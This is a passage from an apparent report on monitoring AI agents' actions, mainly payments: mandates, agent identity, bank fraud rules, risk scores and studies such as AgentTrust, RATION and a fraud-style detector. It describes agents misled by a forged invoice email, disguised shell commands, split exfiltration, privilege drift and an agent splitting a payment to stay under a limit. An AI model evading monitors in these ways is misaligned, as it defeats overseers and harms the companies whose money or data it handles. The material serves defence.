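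Other payment schemes use similar limits. agenticcommerce.dev's *Delegate payment* specifies an allowance with a maximum amount, a merchant and an expiry time. Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard has released as open source. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an authentication industry group, explains that AP2 defines how the parties to a payment express and pass on the user's consent, while Verifiable Intent gives them a common form of evidence that each can check.

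A program can enforce only limits written in a form it can compare. In agent-intent's *Verifiable Intent*, programs verify the amount, payee and merchant, but a product's name, colour and size are included only for information. AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A program can easily check the price, but it can check the position only if the agent lists acceptable tickets by their codes or someone defines a new kind of limit. A merchant that is unsure can ask the user to come back and confirm.

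Mastercard concedes that a payment can be technically authorised without reflecting what the user intended. For example, an agent that bought two tickets behind a pillar for $990 would have stayed within the price limit.

### The invoice, with a signature and with a mandate

Suppose the purchasing agent signs its order to pay £4,800 to the new account, and the bank checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the order came from software the purchasing firm vouches for and, if it covers the message body, that nobody changed the account number in transit. The agent's genuine payments would carry valid signatures too, so among this agent's payments a valid signature has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help the bank tell whether this one is genuine.

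Signed requests as a group may turn out to be safer than unsigned ones, because criminals who run their own agents may not want to register them with anyone. That would be a reason to check unsigned requests more carefully, but it would not help when a reputable agent signs a request based on a forged email.

A mandate might stop this payment. AP2's first version was designed around cards, with bank transfers planned for later, so applying it to this invoice is hypothetical. Suppose the company's finance manager signs a mandate that lets the agent pay this supplier up to £5,000 once a month for a year. The £4,800 is within the limit, so whether the mandate stops the payment depends on how it identifies the supplier.

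If the mandate includes the bank account in the company's records, the payment to the new account does not match it. The bank can refuse the payment without seeing the email or estimating the chance of fraud, because the customer did not allow that payment. If the mandate includes only the supplier's name, the payment could well pass. AP2 describes a merchant by an identifier, a name and an optional website, so the company would have to link that identifier to a bank account for the mandate to catch this fraud.

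The result also depends on when someone signs. A mandate signed in January, before the forged email arrived, can't contain the criminal's account number. If the agent instead asks an employee to approve each payment, it may show them the new account number with the explanation from the email. If the employee believes the explanation, they will sign, and the fraudulent payment will have a valid mandate. Authorised payment fraud against human customers already works this way.

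A mandate can also go out of date. Borthwick, in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, argues that limits of this kind can authorise an action but do not tie it to conditions at the time it happens. If the company cancels the order in March, a mandate that runs until December still allows the payment. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, which is easy when the agent is buying a pair of trainers but defeats the purpose of a standing instruction. The bank also cannot tell from the mandate whether a supplier has really changed banks. Somebody at the company would have to call the supplier on a known number and then sign a new mandate.

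Despite these weaknesses, a monitor has much better information than it had before. A mandate narrows the gap that worried Freshfields' lawyers, because the bank can compare the payment with what the payer allowed. Any mismatch is a feature of the request, like an unusual amount or a new payee. Anthropic's check in Claude Code, by contrast, has to infer the limits from a user's messages.

### What identity is good for

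A mandate depends on identity, since a bank has to know whose signature is on it. A criminal who could sign as the finance manager could write any limits they liked into the mandate. In one version of AP2, the company that provides the agent signs for the user, and the bank has to trust that company's claim that the user agreed.

Identity also lets a site build a record of an agent's behaviour. Meunier and Major make this their first objective, so that a site can recognise a party it has dealt with before. An operator with a good record has a reason to protect it, and a site can contact the operator when its agent misbehaves. But an operator with a bad record can start a new one under another web address, and Web Bot Auth does not try to prevent this. A long good record is therefore much more useful to a site than the absence of a bad one.

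When a criminal steals an agent's private key, sites need to stop trusting that key quickly. Web Bot Auth handles this poorly. The operator can remove the public key from the web address where it is published, but sites that saved a copy go on accepting signatures until they fetch a new copy. In the draft's example, a site may keep its copy for a day. Signatures that expire within minutes don't solve this, because the thief can use the stolen key to make new ones. A site that hears about the theft can block the web address where the key was published.

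Liability is perhaps the strongest practical argument for signed records. Under AP2, the merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts. Together, the receipts and mandates show what the user approved and what each company saw. If the finance manager's mandate included the supplier's old account and the bank paid a different one, the company would have strong evidence that the bank was at fault. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep the records or how to retrieve them in a dispute, and it can't settle who pays. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, based on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk managers at online retailers, calls liability unresolved.

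An opinion article in American Banker argues that the industry is repeating an old mistake by developing agent payments faster than ways to verify the agents. Shops began accepting cards online before fraud controls were in place, and the resulting fraud cost billions. The analogy fits impostors, such as a criminal's software posing as a customer's agent with stolen card details. It is weaker for dangers that begin inside an honest operator's agent, such as overeagerness, a mistake or a planted instruction, because the resulting actions would all carry a valid signature.

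### Few agents identify themselves

Most agents don't yet use any of this. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports figures from Arkose Labs, which monitors traffic for banks, technology companies, and gaming and travel sites. In the third quarter of 2026, 97.7% of the agent sessions that Arkose judged legitimate disclosed no verified identity, so a site that admitted only agents with a verified identity would have turned them away.

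Arkose sells software for detecting agents, and that business would suffer if they all identified themselves. It also decided for itself which sessions came from agents and which were legitimate. The figure may also depend heavily on Muse, Meta's personal agent, which appears to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser and whose sessions rose more than thirtyfold in September. On the other hand, the count omits any agents that Arkose failed to detect, and those presumably had not identified themselves.

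Limited independent evidence supports this. Of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested, Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself. Operators who expect identified agents to be blocked have little reason to identify theirs.

Meunier and Major let operators choose whether to sign, and they insist that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender. Arkose's data support the second point. Another agent, Instinct, used techniques common among attackers, and 96.8% of its sessions looked medium or high risk, but Arkose linked no sessions from Instinct or Muse to an attack.

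Banks are nevertheless unhappy about agents that do not identify themselves. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal AI agents operating in customers' accounts. In September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB published a joint report on shopping agents. According to the Reuters account in Tuoi Tre News' *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks said consumers worry they may "lose their money to scams and fraud". The banks also warned that agents may enter customers' card details directly into websites or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection.

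Banks want to discuss with policymakers a requirement to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction. They also call for an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). With that record, a bank could check a payment against the customer's request, which it could not do with only the agent's name.

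The banks are joining work already under way. *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) points out that payment and technology companies are going ahead with their own systems. Google and Mastercard have given AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, whose payments group will develop them into common specifications. In April 2026, the alliance also announced a separate group on how users can securely delegate actions to agents, as PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports.

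## Scoring what is requested, whom it targets and how it is framed

A mandate gives a monitor a definite standard to compare an action with, but most of what agents do has no written mandate. Without one, the monitor has to estimate the chance of harm from what the action requests, whom or what it targets, and how it is framed. Banks have scored payments by amount and payee for years, and the law specifies some of what they look at.

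### What banks already have to check

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires payment firms to run monitoring that can detect unauthorised or fraudulent payments and takes account of what is typical for the customer. Under Article 2, the monitoring must consider at least five factors: lists of stolen or compromised credentials, the amount, known fraud scenarios, signs of malware while the customer is proving their identity, and, where the firm supplied the customer's device or software, a log of its use. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and its version of Article 2 has the same wording as the European Commission's 2023 consolidated text.

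This list gives only limited support to request-based monitoring. Stolen credentials, malware and device logs all help show whether an impostor is giving the order. Only the amount is clearly a feature of the request, while a known fraud scenario could involve almost anything, including CEO fraud. The emphasis on who is giving the order makes sense in a regulation about authentication, which mainly aims to stop thieves from using other people's accounts.

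Article 18 of the European Commission's rule lets a bank skip strong authentication for a remote payment if the amount and the bank's fraud rate for that type of payment are within set limits and a real-time check finds nothing wrong. The check covers abnormal spending or behaviour, unusual information about the payer's device or software, malware, known fraud scenarios, an abnormal location for the payer and a high-risk location for the payee. The bank must combine factors such as past spending, payment history and location into a risk score for each transaction, using a formula it chooses.

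Agents will change some of these signals more than others. A company that hands its payments to an agent may change its device, software, location and typing habits in a single day, and all of these changes will look abnormal to the bank even though nothing is wrong. Its suppliers and the usual size of their invoices stay the same. The bank can learn the agent's habits in time, but until then the payee and the amount are more reliable evidence.

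The EU is close to adopting a Payment Services Regulation that strengthens the duty to monitor. The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps the same five factors. It requires the payer's bank to monitor each payment before executing it, and the payee's bank to do so before releasing the money. If the payer's bank can't show the payer that both banks did this, it must refund the payment, unless the payer acted fraudulently.

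In *The monitoring you have to prove*, Berryman (2026) points out that this refund would not depend on whether the customer authorised the payment. The same text states that passing strong authentication does not necessarily prove authorisation. Berryman, who writes about payment authentication from inside the industry, gives the example of a customer who completes the check while a fraudster coaches them over the phone.

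None of this is law yet. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, but Parliament still had to hold its second reading before signature and publication, as Berryman (2026) explained a few days later in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. Reports differ on when the new duties will start to apply. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, an Italian news agency report, puts the start between 18 and 21 months after publication. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, a law firm's summary of the compromise text, gives 21 months after the regulation enters into force, and 27 months for its articles on verifying payees. Either way, the duties will not apply before 2028.

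### What the action requests

Request features describe what will happen if the action goes ahead. For a payment, the main one is the amount, which a bank compares with the customer's history. For other actions, a monitor can look at the type of action, whether anyone can undo it, how sensitive the data is, and whether the agent would gain new privileges, for example by obtaining an administrator's password.

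Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, shows how a monitor can put such different actions into one form. AgentTrust is open-source software that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. It represents each action as a record with seven fields:

- the type of action, from a list of eleven that includes deleting a file, running a shell command and using a credential
- the name of the tool
- a description in ordinary language
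- the parameters, such as a file name or an amount
- the raw payload, which is the exact command, web address or query
- an optional session number
- the time

None of the seven fields records which model is acting. In the invoice case, the record would show a call to the company's payment tool, with £4,800 and the new account number among its parameters.

AgentTrust first rewrites the raw payload into plainer versions, because people can disguise a shell command, for example by storing the name of the delete command in a variable and then calling the variable. It searches all versions for 42 risky patterns and applies 170 written rules, then allows the action, allows it with a warning, blocks it or sends it for review. AgentTrust bases the result on the riskiest version, so a command that looks harmless only when disguised does not get through. If the rules leave a case unclear, AgentTrust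 can consult an AI model, and if that model is unavailable, the action goes to review.

On 300 test scenarios that Yang released with the software, AgentTrust gave the intended verdict in 95.0% of cases but the intended risk level in only 73.7%. On another 630 scenarios, its verdict was right 96.7% of the time, and about 93% of the time for disguised shell commands. Yang had patched the rules before that second evaluation and does not present it as a test on unseen cases. It is also hard to estimate performance in real use from these figures, because dangerous actions are far more common in curated scenarios than in ordinary work, and overall accuracy does not separate missed attacks from false alarms.

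A monitor can read the type of action and the amount directly from the tool call. Sensitivity is harder to judge, because a file called "notes" could hold a shopping list or medical records, so someone has to have labelled it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, warns that without reliable labels the monitor either refuses too much or relies on information from the model it is supposed to control.

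Some request features also indicate how bad an error would be more than how likely one is. Deleting a company's only backup by mistake would be disastrous, but that alone doesn't make the deletion likely to be a mistake. A monitor that adds irreversibility to a score for the probability of harm mixes up severity with probability. A cleaner method is to estimate the probability first, then require more certainty before allowing irreversible actions.

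The main weakness of request features is that harmful and harmless requests can be identical. Deleting 400 files may be what the user wanted. A payment of £4,800 is normal for many companies, and an email tool can accept a valid message whose text contains another customer's data. A harmful job can also consist of many small actions, none of which looks unusual by itself.

### Whom or what it targets

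Invoice fraud almost always leaves a trace in the target of the payment, because the criminal needs the money to reach an account they control. The simplest target feature is whether the purchasing company has paid that account before. A monitor at the company can check this in the supplier records, and the bank can check the payment history.

A monitor can check whether an email's recipient is inside or outside the organisation. Surapani and colleagues suggest that email tools should also distinguish approved recipients from inferred ones, which the agent worked out for itself and nobody approved. The same distinction suits payments. The new account number is an inferred target because the agent took it from an email and no one at the company put it in the supplier records.

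A payee-name check compares the name the payer enters with the name on the destination account. If a criminal tells the company to pay "Harris Packaging Ltd" into a personal account, the check should trigger a warning. British banks have offered this check for several years. In the EU, it has been compulsory for instant payments in euros since October 2025, according to Projective Group's *Breakthrough in the European payments landscape*. Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* explains that the new regulation will extend the check to credit transfers that the instant-payment rules do not cover.

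It is difficult to say how much fraud the check prevents. Invoice scams still succeed in Britain years after the large banks introduced it, but UK Finance's count leaves out any company that sees a warning, telephones its supplier and cancels the payment. Criminals who expect a warning may also move to another kind of scam.

The check also has gaps. A criminal can open an account in a matching or very similar name, or explain a mismatch in advance, perhaps by claiming that a finance company now collects payment on the supplier's invoices. Honest businesses trade under names that differ from the ones on their accounts, so people get used to dismissing the warnings.

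Using an agent could make this better or worse. An agent that clicks through web pages may dismiss a warning meant for a human, especially if the sender of the email told it to expect one. But the company can program the harness to stop every payment for which the names don't match, no matter how many warnings there have been.

Banks can learn more about an account by sharing data. Under the Council's text, banks would have to exchange data when they have objective reasons to suspect fraud by a customer. They could share payee identifiers, transaction details and device data, but not information on how a payer typically behaves. They could not close a customer's account solely on another bank's information without assessing it themselves. A company running an agent has no similar data exchange, so banks have better information for scoring the target of a request.

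The vulnerability of the person affected also matters. In payment fraud the vulnerable person is usually the payer, such as an elderly customer whom someone is coaching. With agents it may be the recipient, such as a teenager who is sent a loan offer. Monitors seldom have data on a recipient's age or health, and collecting it for everyone an agent contacts would be a serious intrusion. Under the Council's text, banks are to consider their most vulnerable customers when they issue fraud warnings, but vulnerability is not among the factors that monitoring must take into account.

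Target features can cause both false alarms and missed attacks. New payees are usually legitimate, because companies take on suppliers and suppliers change banks. A familiar target may be dangerous, because a criminal can take over a real supplier's bank account or a colleague's mailbox, which already has a good history.

### How it is framed

The message behind a fraudulent payment often has to persuade someone to skip a check. It may say the payment is late, the deal is confidential or the chief executive has already agreed. It may also change the usual procedure, for example by giving new bank details or asking the recipient not to phone the office. A monitor needs the text of the message to measure these features, and only the deployer is likely to have it. The Council's text limits the payer's bank to a list of permitted data, which includes account history, transaction details, and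 session and device data, but not the supplier's email.

Banks can sometimes detect pressure on a customer indirectly. Berryman suggests looking for a phone call in progress while the customer confirms a payment, or for a confirmation much faster than usual for that customer. Neither sign proves fraud, and neither is useful when an agent is paying, because nobody can coach it over the phone and it always confirms quickly.

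Email security companies have studied fraudulent business messages for longer than anyone has monitored agents. *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that the security company Barracuda Networks used against emails impersonating a company's employees. One part examined the sender, for example whether replies would go to a different address and how often that name and address had appeared together before. Another part examined the wording and any links. On a collection with more than 4,000 attacks, 98.2% of the emails the detector flagged were real attacks, and it wrongly flagged fewer than one in five million emails.

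That is a remarkable result for such a rare event, and it depended on combining the wording with a record of who normally writes from which address, because real finance directors also ask for urgent transfers. The result is of limited help with the £4,800 because criminals in invoice scams often write from the supplier's own mailbox, where the name, address and reply address are all genuine. The study was also done before criminals could ask a language model to rewrite a threatening email in a calm and friendly tone.

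Framing is worth measuring when a message is meant to influence a person, because pressure is part of how such a message works. Suppose that 40% of fraudulent payment requests sound urgent and 20% of honest ones do (both figures are invented). Urgency then has a likelihood ratio of 2. A calm message has a ratio of 60% to 80%, or 0.75, so it slightly lowers the odds of fraud. If criminals learn about the monitor and make only 20% of their messages urgent, both ratios become 1 and the feature is useless. The criminals lose only the victims who would have checked the request if they hadn't been rushed.

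A criminal writing to an AI agent may lose nothing by leaving out urgency, secrecy and claims of authority. If the agent pays whatever account the latest email gives, a single polite sentence with the new account number may be enough, and a monitor that looks for those cues would find none.

A monitor should not treat an agent's unconfirmed explanation as evidence of safety. Suppose the purchasing agent adds the note "Supplier confirmed the change by telephone" to the payment. The note may repeat a lie from the email, or the agent may have made it up. If the monitor lowers the score because of the note, anyone who can influence the agent's text can influence the monitor's decision. Anthropic withholds its agent's explanations from its pre-action check for this reason. A monitor that does read explanations should let them raise the score but never lower it until somebody has confirmed them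 independently.

Surapani and colleagues argue that filters for planted instructions only make an attack less likely to succeed, and that a failure rate of a few per cent is too high for irreversible actions because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Surapani and colleagues would keep the filters as an extra layer and rely mainly on strict limits on what the agent may do.

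### From features to a score

Surapani and colleagues propose that a monitor weigh five kinds of risk before a tool call runs. The table applies them to the invoice.

| Kind of risk | What the monitor looks at | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Whether the call reads, writes, deletes, sends, deploys or transfers | It transfers money |
| Resource | Regulated data, live systems or financial accounts | It uses the company's bank account |
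| Context | Influence from untrusted content, or signs of planted instructions | The account number came from an email |
| Delegation | Whether the chain of authority is complete, narrow enough and still valid | An employee asked for the invoice to be paid, but no one approved the new account |
| Behavioural | Departures from the usual sequence, volume, destination or parameters | The destination is new |

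Action risk and resource risk are features of the request, and behavioural risk includes the target. Context risk covers where the data came from and some of how the request is framed. Delegation risk concerns the principal's authority, and signed identities and mandates help with it. The list of risks does not include the model's name, although a deployer could add it.

They also keep absolute prohibitions outside the score. For example, a company may forbid its agents to send personal data to an outside address without explicit approval. A program should enforce that rule directly, however safe the rest of the action looks. Otherwise, a familiar recipient, a small file and a period of low activity could produce a score that allows an action the company forbids. The score determines only whether an action that the rules permit needs extra approval or logging.

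Surapani and colleagues drew this design from a review of other work and have not tested a scorer of this kind. They call calibration the main open question, meaning how to set the score so that it prevents attacks without blocking too many legitimate actions.

A monitor can build such a score from likelihood ratios. Suppose 1 payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 9,999 before the monitor examines the payment. The ratios in the next table are invented. The amount counts as unusual because this supplier's invoices are normally around £1,500.

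| Feature of the payment | Likelihood ratio | Odds of fraud so far | Chance of fraud |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None yet | – | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| New payee account | 20 | 20 to 9,999 | 0.2% |
| Unusual amount | 3 | 60 to 9,999 | 0.6% |
| Bank details from an untrusted email | 10 | 600 to 9,999 | 5.7% |
| Urgent wording | 2 | 1,200 to 9,999 | 10.7% |

Together the four features multiply the odds by 1,200, which brings the chance of fraud to about 11%. Roughly eight out of nine such payments would still be genuine, so refusing them all would annoy a lot of suppliers. But a one-in-nine chance of losing £4,800 easily justifies phoning the supplier on a number the company already has.

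The bank sees the new account and the amount, which would raise its score to only 0.6%. The deployer also has the email, and its score could reach 11% if it keeps the company's payment history. In general, according to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the resource is harder to get around than one close to the model, but it has less information about the task and the reasons for the request.

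The model's name could go into the same table. If the bank or the deployer knew that the acting model was twice as common among fraudulent payments as among harmless ones, the chance of fraud would rise from 11% to about 19%. The name would then be as informative as the urgent wording.

### Why the result is probably too high

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the features are independent. In this example they aren't, so the monitor partly counts the same fact twice. Honest suppliers often email their bank details, so an account that the company has never paid before is much more likely than a familiar one to have come from an email.

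To correct for this, the monitor must use the ratio for the email among payments to new accounts. Suppose that 60% of frauds involving a new account use details from an untrusted email, and that 20% of harmless payments to new accounts do too. The ratio for the email is then 3, instead of the 10 in the table. The four features now multiply the odds by 360, and the chance of fraud is 3.5%. If such details were equally common in fraudulent and harmless payments to new accounts, the ratio would be 1 and the chance of fraud would be 1.2%.

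So the same payment can score from about 1% to 11%, depending on an overlap that the company may never have measured. The overlap affects the percentages more than the ranking of payments. A payment with all four features will usually still rank above a payment with only one, so the scores may be good enough for deciding what to check first, but not for telling a manager that a payment has an 11% chance of being fraudulent.

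Multiplying the ratios can also make the result too low. An invoice from an old supplier is ordinary, and so is a new account for a new supplier, but an old supplier with a new account is the pattern that invoice fraud requires. That combination may be far more suspicious than multiplying the two separate ratios would indicate. A monitor can treat it as its own feature if an investigator has written it down or software has found it in past cases. Banks can estimate such ratios from many confirmed frauds, but most companies that run agents have hardly any.

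### Which features are costly to fake

Likelihood ratios from past cases are based on people who didn't know or didn't care how the monitor worked. Once people know and care, the features that stay useful are the ones they can't change without giving up some of what they want.

Framing is the easiest to change, since a criminal can rewrite an email in seconds. The amount is harder, because a criminal who asks for £480 to avoid attention gives up nine tenths of the money or has to succeed ten times. The destination is usually the hardest, because the theft is pointless unless the money reaches someone who will pass it on. The criminal can open an account in a convincing name, recruit a person who already has one or take over the supplier's account, but each of these takes time and gives the banks more evidence to find.

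Something similar applies when the danger comes from the agent itself. An agent with its own goal could describe an action however it liked, but to copy a customer database, it would still have to read the database and send the data somewhere. An overeager agent may give a sincere and convincing reason for deleting a folder, but the deletion has the same effect.

The argument applies to what an action does, not how it is written. AgentTrust needs a component to undo the disguises on shell commands because their text is almost as easy to change as the tone of an email. Targets can also be disguised to some extent. Yang describes an agent that sends out a customer database through a connection it is allowed to use. A monitor that checks only the address would find a permitted destination, so it also has to check what the agent is sending.

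The argument for this kind of scoring is weakest where the harm lies in the content of an ordinary action. An agent that plants a subtle security flaw while editing a program makes the same kind of request, to the same file, as an agent editing it properly. Similarly, a bad medical answer goes to the same patient as a good one. The type of action, the amount and the recipient reveal little in either case, so somebody has to check the code or the answer itself. Payments, deletions and data transfers suit this scoring much better, because a monitor can observe most of what makes them harmful.

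## Harm spread over many actions, and adversaries who adapt

Scoring one action at a time misses harm that exists only in a combination of actions. An agent may have permission and good reason to read a confidential customer file, and also to email someone outside the company. If it emails the file to a stranger, it has leaked the data. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps restarting a service because of misleading text in a log. The agent is allowed to restart the service, but doing so repeatedly keeps the service offline. The same kind of harm can happen without an attacker. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends an outside service millions of queries an hour and slows it down for everybody else.

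### What a payment monitor remembers

A thief with a stolen card may make several small purchases, none of which looks odd. Payment monitors therefore keep a history and compute features from it:

- counts over a time window, known as velocity features, such as the number of payments from an account in the past ten minutes
- running totals, such as the amount paid to one recipient this week
- first-time flags, which mark a recipient or device that the customer has never used before
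- links between accounts, such as a shared email or network address

A monitor of agents can use counts, first-time flags and links between cases. A count would expose the repeated restarts and the millions of queries, and a first-time flag would mark the stranger who received the file. Links also help investigators. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel company Booking.com recommend investigating similar cases together, since they may belong to the same attack.

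Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, measured how much a payment's transaction history helps AI models detect fraud, using 16,140 transactions from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. They asked general-purpose models to rate the risk of each payment, first from the payment alone and then with up to 15 earlier transactions and a summary of their timing. With the history, GPT-5.4 blocked fewer payments (8.6% instead of 10.3%) but caught more fraud, with recall up 6.8 percentage points and precision up 6.7. The improvement therefore came from the information in the history, not from stricter blocking.

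### Fraud features applied to agents

*A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for AI agents built on the same principle. The detector runs after the agent proposes an action and before the harness executes it. It computes 42 features in five groups from the session so far and passes them to XGBoost, the decision-tree method that also did best at identifying models from their clicks. Depending on XGBoost's score, the harness allows the action, restricts the agent or blocks the action.

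Yu and colleagues found no public collection of labelled multi-step attacks, so they generated 12,000 interactions from templates. These imitate ordinary work with files, email, web pages and shell commands. The attacks follow four patterns:

- split exfiltration, in which the agent reads a sensitive file and then emails an outside recipient
- context laundering, in which harmless web fetches come before the sensitive read and the email
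- privilege drift, in which the agent moves step by step from low-risk tools to high-risk ones
- staged burst, in which the agent reads several sensitive files in a row and then sends data out once

They trained the detector on 60% of the interactions and tested it on 2,400 others, half of them attacks. For comparison, they tested a keyword rule and two classifiers that used a language model to represent the text.

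| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks stopped | Time per check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword rule | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Text model, current turn only | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 15% | 43.0 ms |
| Text model, last three turns | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 77% | 43.1 ms |
| Yu and colleagues' detector | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 92% | 4.6 ms |

The detector stopped 92% of attacks, but its recall was only 0.66. Recall is lower because Yu and colleagues scored every partial history separately and labelled all of an attack's turns as adversarial, including early ones in which nothing suspicious had happened yet. The detector can miss those turns and still stop the attack if it flags a later one in time. Its precision of 0.90 was measured on a test set that is half attacks, and would be far lower in ordinary use.

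The next table shows what each group of features contributed. For each group, Yu and colleagues trained one version of the detector on that group alone and another on all the other features.

| Group | Examples | Features | F1 alone | F1 without it |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt | Length, suspicious keywords | 11 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Session | Retries, denied actions, variety of tools | 8 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
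| Tool | Which tool, and whether it suits the request | 6 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Context | Untrusted content, sensitive files | 6 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Fraud-style | Cumulative risk, bursts, new recipients | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| All five | | 42 | 0.81 | – |

The fraud-style features alone performed nearly as well as the full detector. A version trained only on the tool features scored zero, since it correctly flagged no attacks. Harmless sessions also involve reading files and sending emails, so a tool's name reveals little unless the monitor knows what came before it.

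Yu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.76 for the full detector in the main results but 0.81 in the comparison of feature groups, and they do not explain the difference. They also write that removing the fraud-style features hurt performance most. Removing those features did cause the largest drop in the share of attacks stopped, from 94% to 76%, but removing the session features lowered F1 more. Both groups of features depend on history, so the results still support using it.

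A more serious problem is that the features closely match the attack patterns in the templates. One feature measures the gap between a sensitive read and an external email, which is almost the definition of split exfiltration. Another checks whether risk keeps rising from turn to turn, as it does in privilege drift, and a third measures bursts. Training and test sessions came from the same templates, so the result shows that XGBoost can recognise four patterns when it has features designed for them. A harder test would leave one pattern out of training and check whether the detector still caught it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that simulated data cannot reflect the variety of real attacks.

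### A budget for each task

Du and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Perplexity, take their limits from the user's request and from past work, without needing examples of attacks. Before a task starts, a language model extracts any limits from the request, such as a named email recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a total of three emails. It also assigns the task to a category, such as booking travel. Each category has a list of tools agents normally use for it, and budgets for tool calls, for calls that change something or contact an outside party, and for tokens.

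RATION sets each budget from records of earlier, harmless runs, normally at the 95th percentile, so about one harmless run in twenty would exceed it. Ordinary program code then checks every call and blocks any that break the user's limits or use a tool outside the list. When a call would exceed a budget, the program holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises that budget by half. A budget of 20 calls becomes 30 after one warning and 45 after two.

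Du and colleagues tested RATION on four public collections of tasks containing planted instructions. On DTap, the most difficult, attacks succeeded in 38.7% of runs without RATION and 16.5% with it. With RATION, the agents also completed slightly more of the users' tasks under attack, 69.1% compared with 65.7%. On the other three collections, attack success rates were between 47% and 63% without RATION and at most 1.4% with it.

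They also added the controls one at a time, which shows how much of this came from counting. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on DTap's telecom tasks and on AgentDyn, another of the four collections.

| Controls in force | DTap, telecom | AgentDyn |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| User's limits on single calls | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Plus user's limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
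| Plus list of usual tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Plus budgets from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Comparing individual calls with the user's request brought the largest improvement. Totals helped a lot on AgentDyn but only a little on the telecom tasks, where the budgets stopped no further attacks. On AgentDyn, the budgets also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%.

Budgets may be more valuable against overeager agents. Du and colleagues tried RATION on web tasks in which a page was missing or a site refused further requests, with no attacker involved. Without a defence, the agent did something unsafe in 83.3% of the runs with a missing page, usually by searching places the user had not asked it to search. RATION reduced this to zero, although there were only 12 such tasks. An agent that has strayed from its task may well return to it when asked to reconsider,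 whereas an agent with a goal of its own could propose the same call again.

RATION would probably not stop the £4,800 payment. The employee asked the agent to pay the invoice without specifying an account, and RATION does not limit values that the agent discovers while working. One payment wouldn't exceed any budget either. The useful evidence is that the account number came from an email, which counts and totals don't measure.

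Counting an agent's steps cannot detect some harmful combinations. *SEAM* (2026) is a set of computer tasks in which the instruction and screens are harmful only in combination. In such a task, one page might show a customer's nut allergy, another a cake's ingredients, and a third that the cake is for that customer. Every task in *SEAM* has a harmless version with the same steps but one fact changed. A monitor that only counted steps would give both versions the same score, so it would also need a model that can read the pages and connect them.

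### Splitting to stay under a limit

People change their behaviour once they know what a monitor counts. The standard example is structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to avoid a report. American banks must report a person's cash deposits or withdrawals if they total more than $10,000 in a business day. Because the rule uses a daily total, splitting a deposit within the same day at the same bank does not avoid the report.

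The law on structuring covers much more. According to guidance from FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, structuring can involve any amounts, on one or more days and at one or more institutions, provided the purpose is to evade the report. Because banks cannot observe purpose directly, FinCEN tells them that transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect an attempt at evasion. Otherwise, a restaurant that takes $9,000 a day in cash would generate repeated reports. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* notes that a senior Treasury official has called it inefficient to spend time and money on such reports about legitimate businesses.

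Limits on agents have the same weakness, and an agent may exploit it without meaning any harm. Suppose a harness refuses payments above £5,000 and the agent has to pay an invoice for £9,000. The agent might split the payment in two to finish the job. A running total for each recipient would catch this whatever the agent's intent. The company also has an easier task than the bank, since it can ask the employee whether the payment should go ahead.

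### Why cheap features stop working

Computer scientists study this behaviour as strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model it as a game between two players. A player called Jury chooses a classifier. The other player, Contestant, learns what it is and may change their own features, at a cost, before Jury classifies them. Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their original features, while Contestant wants a favourable result. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives the condition under which people change a feature:

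cost of the change < gain from a favourable result

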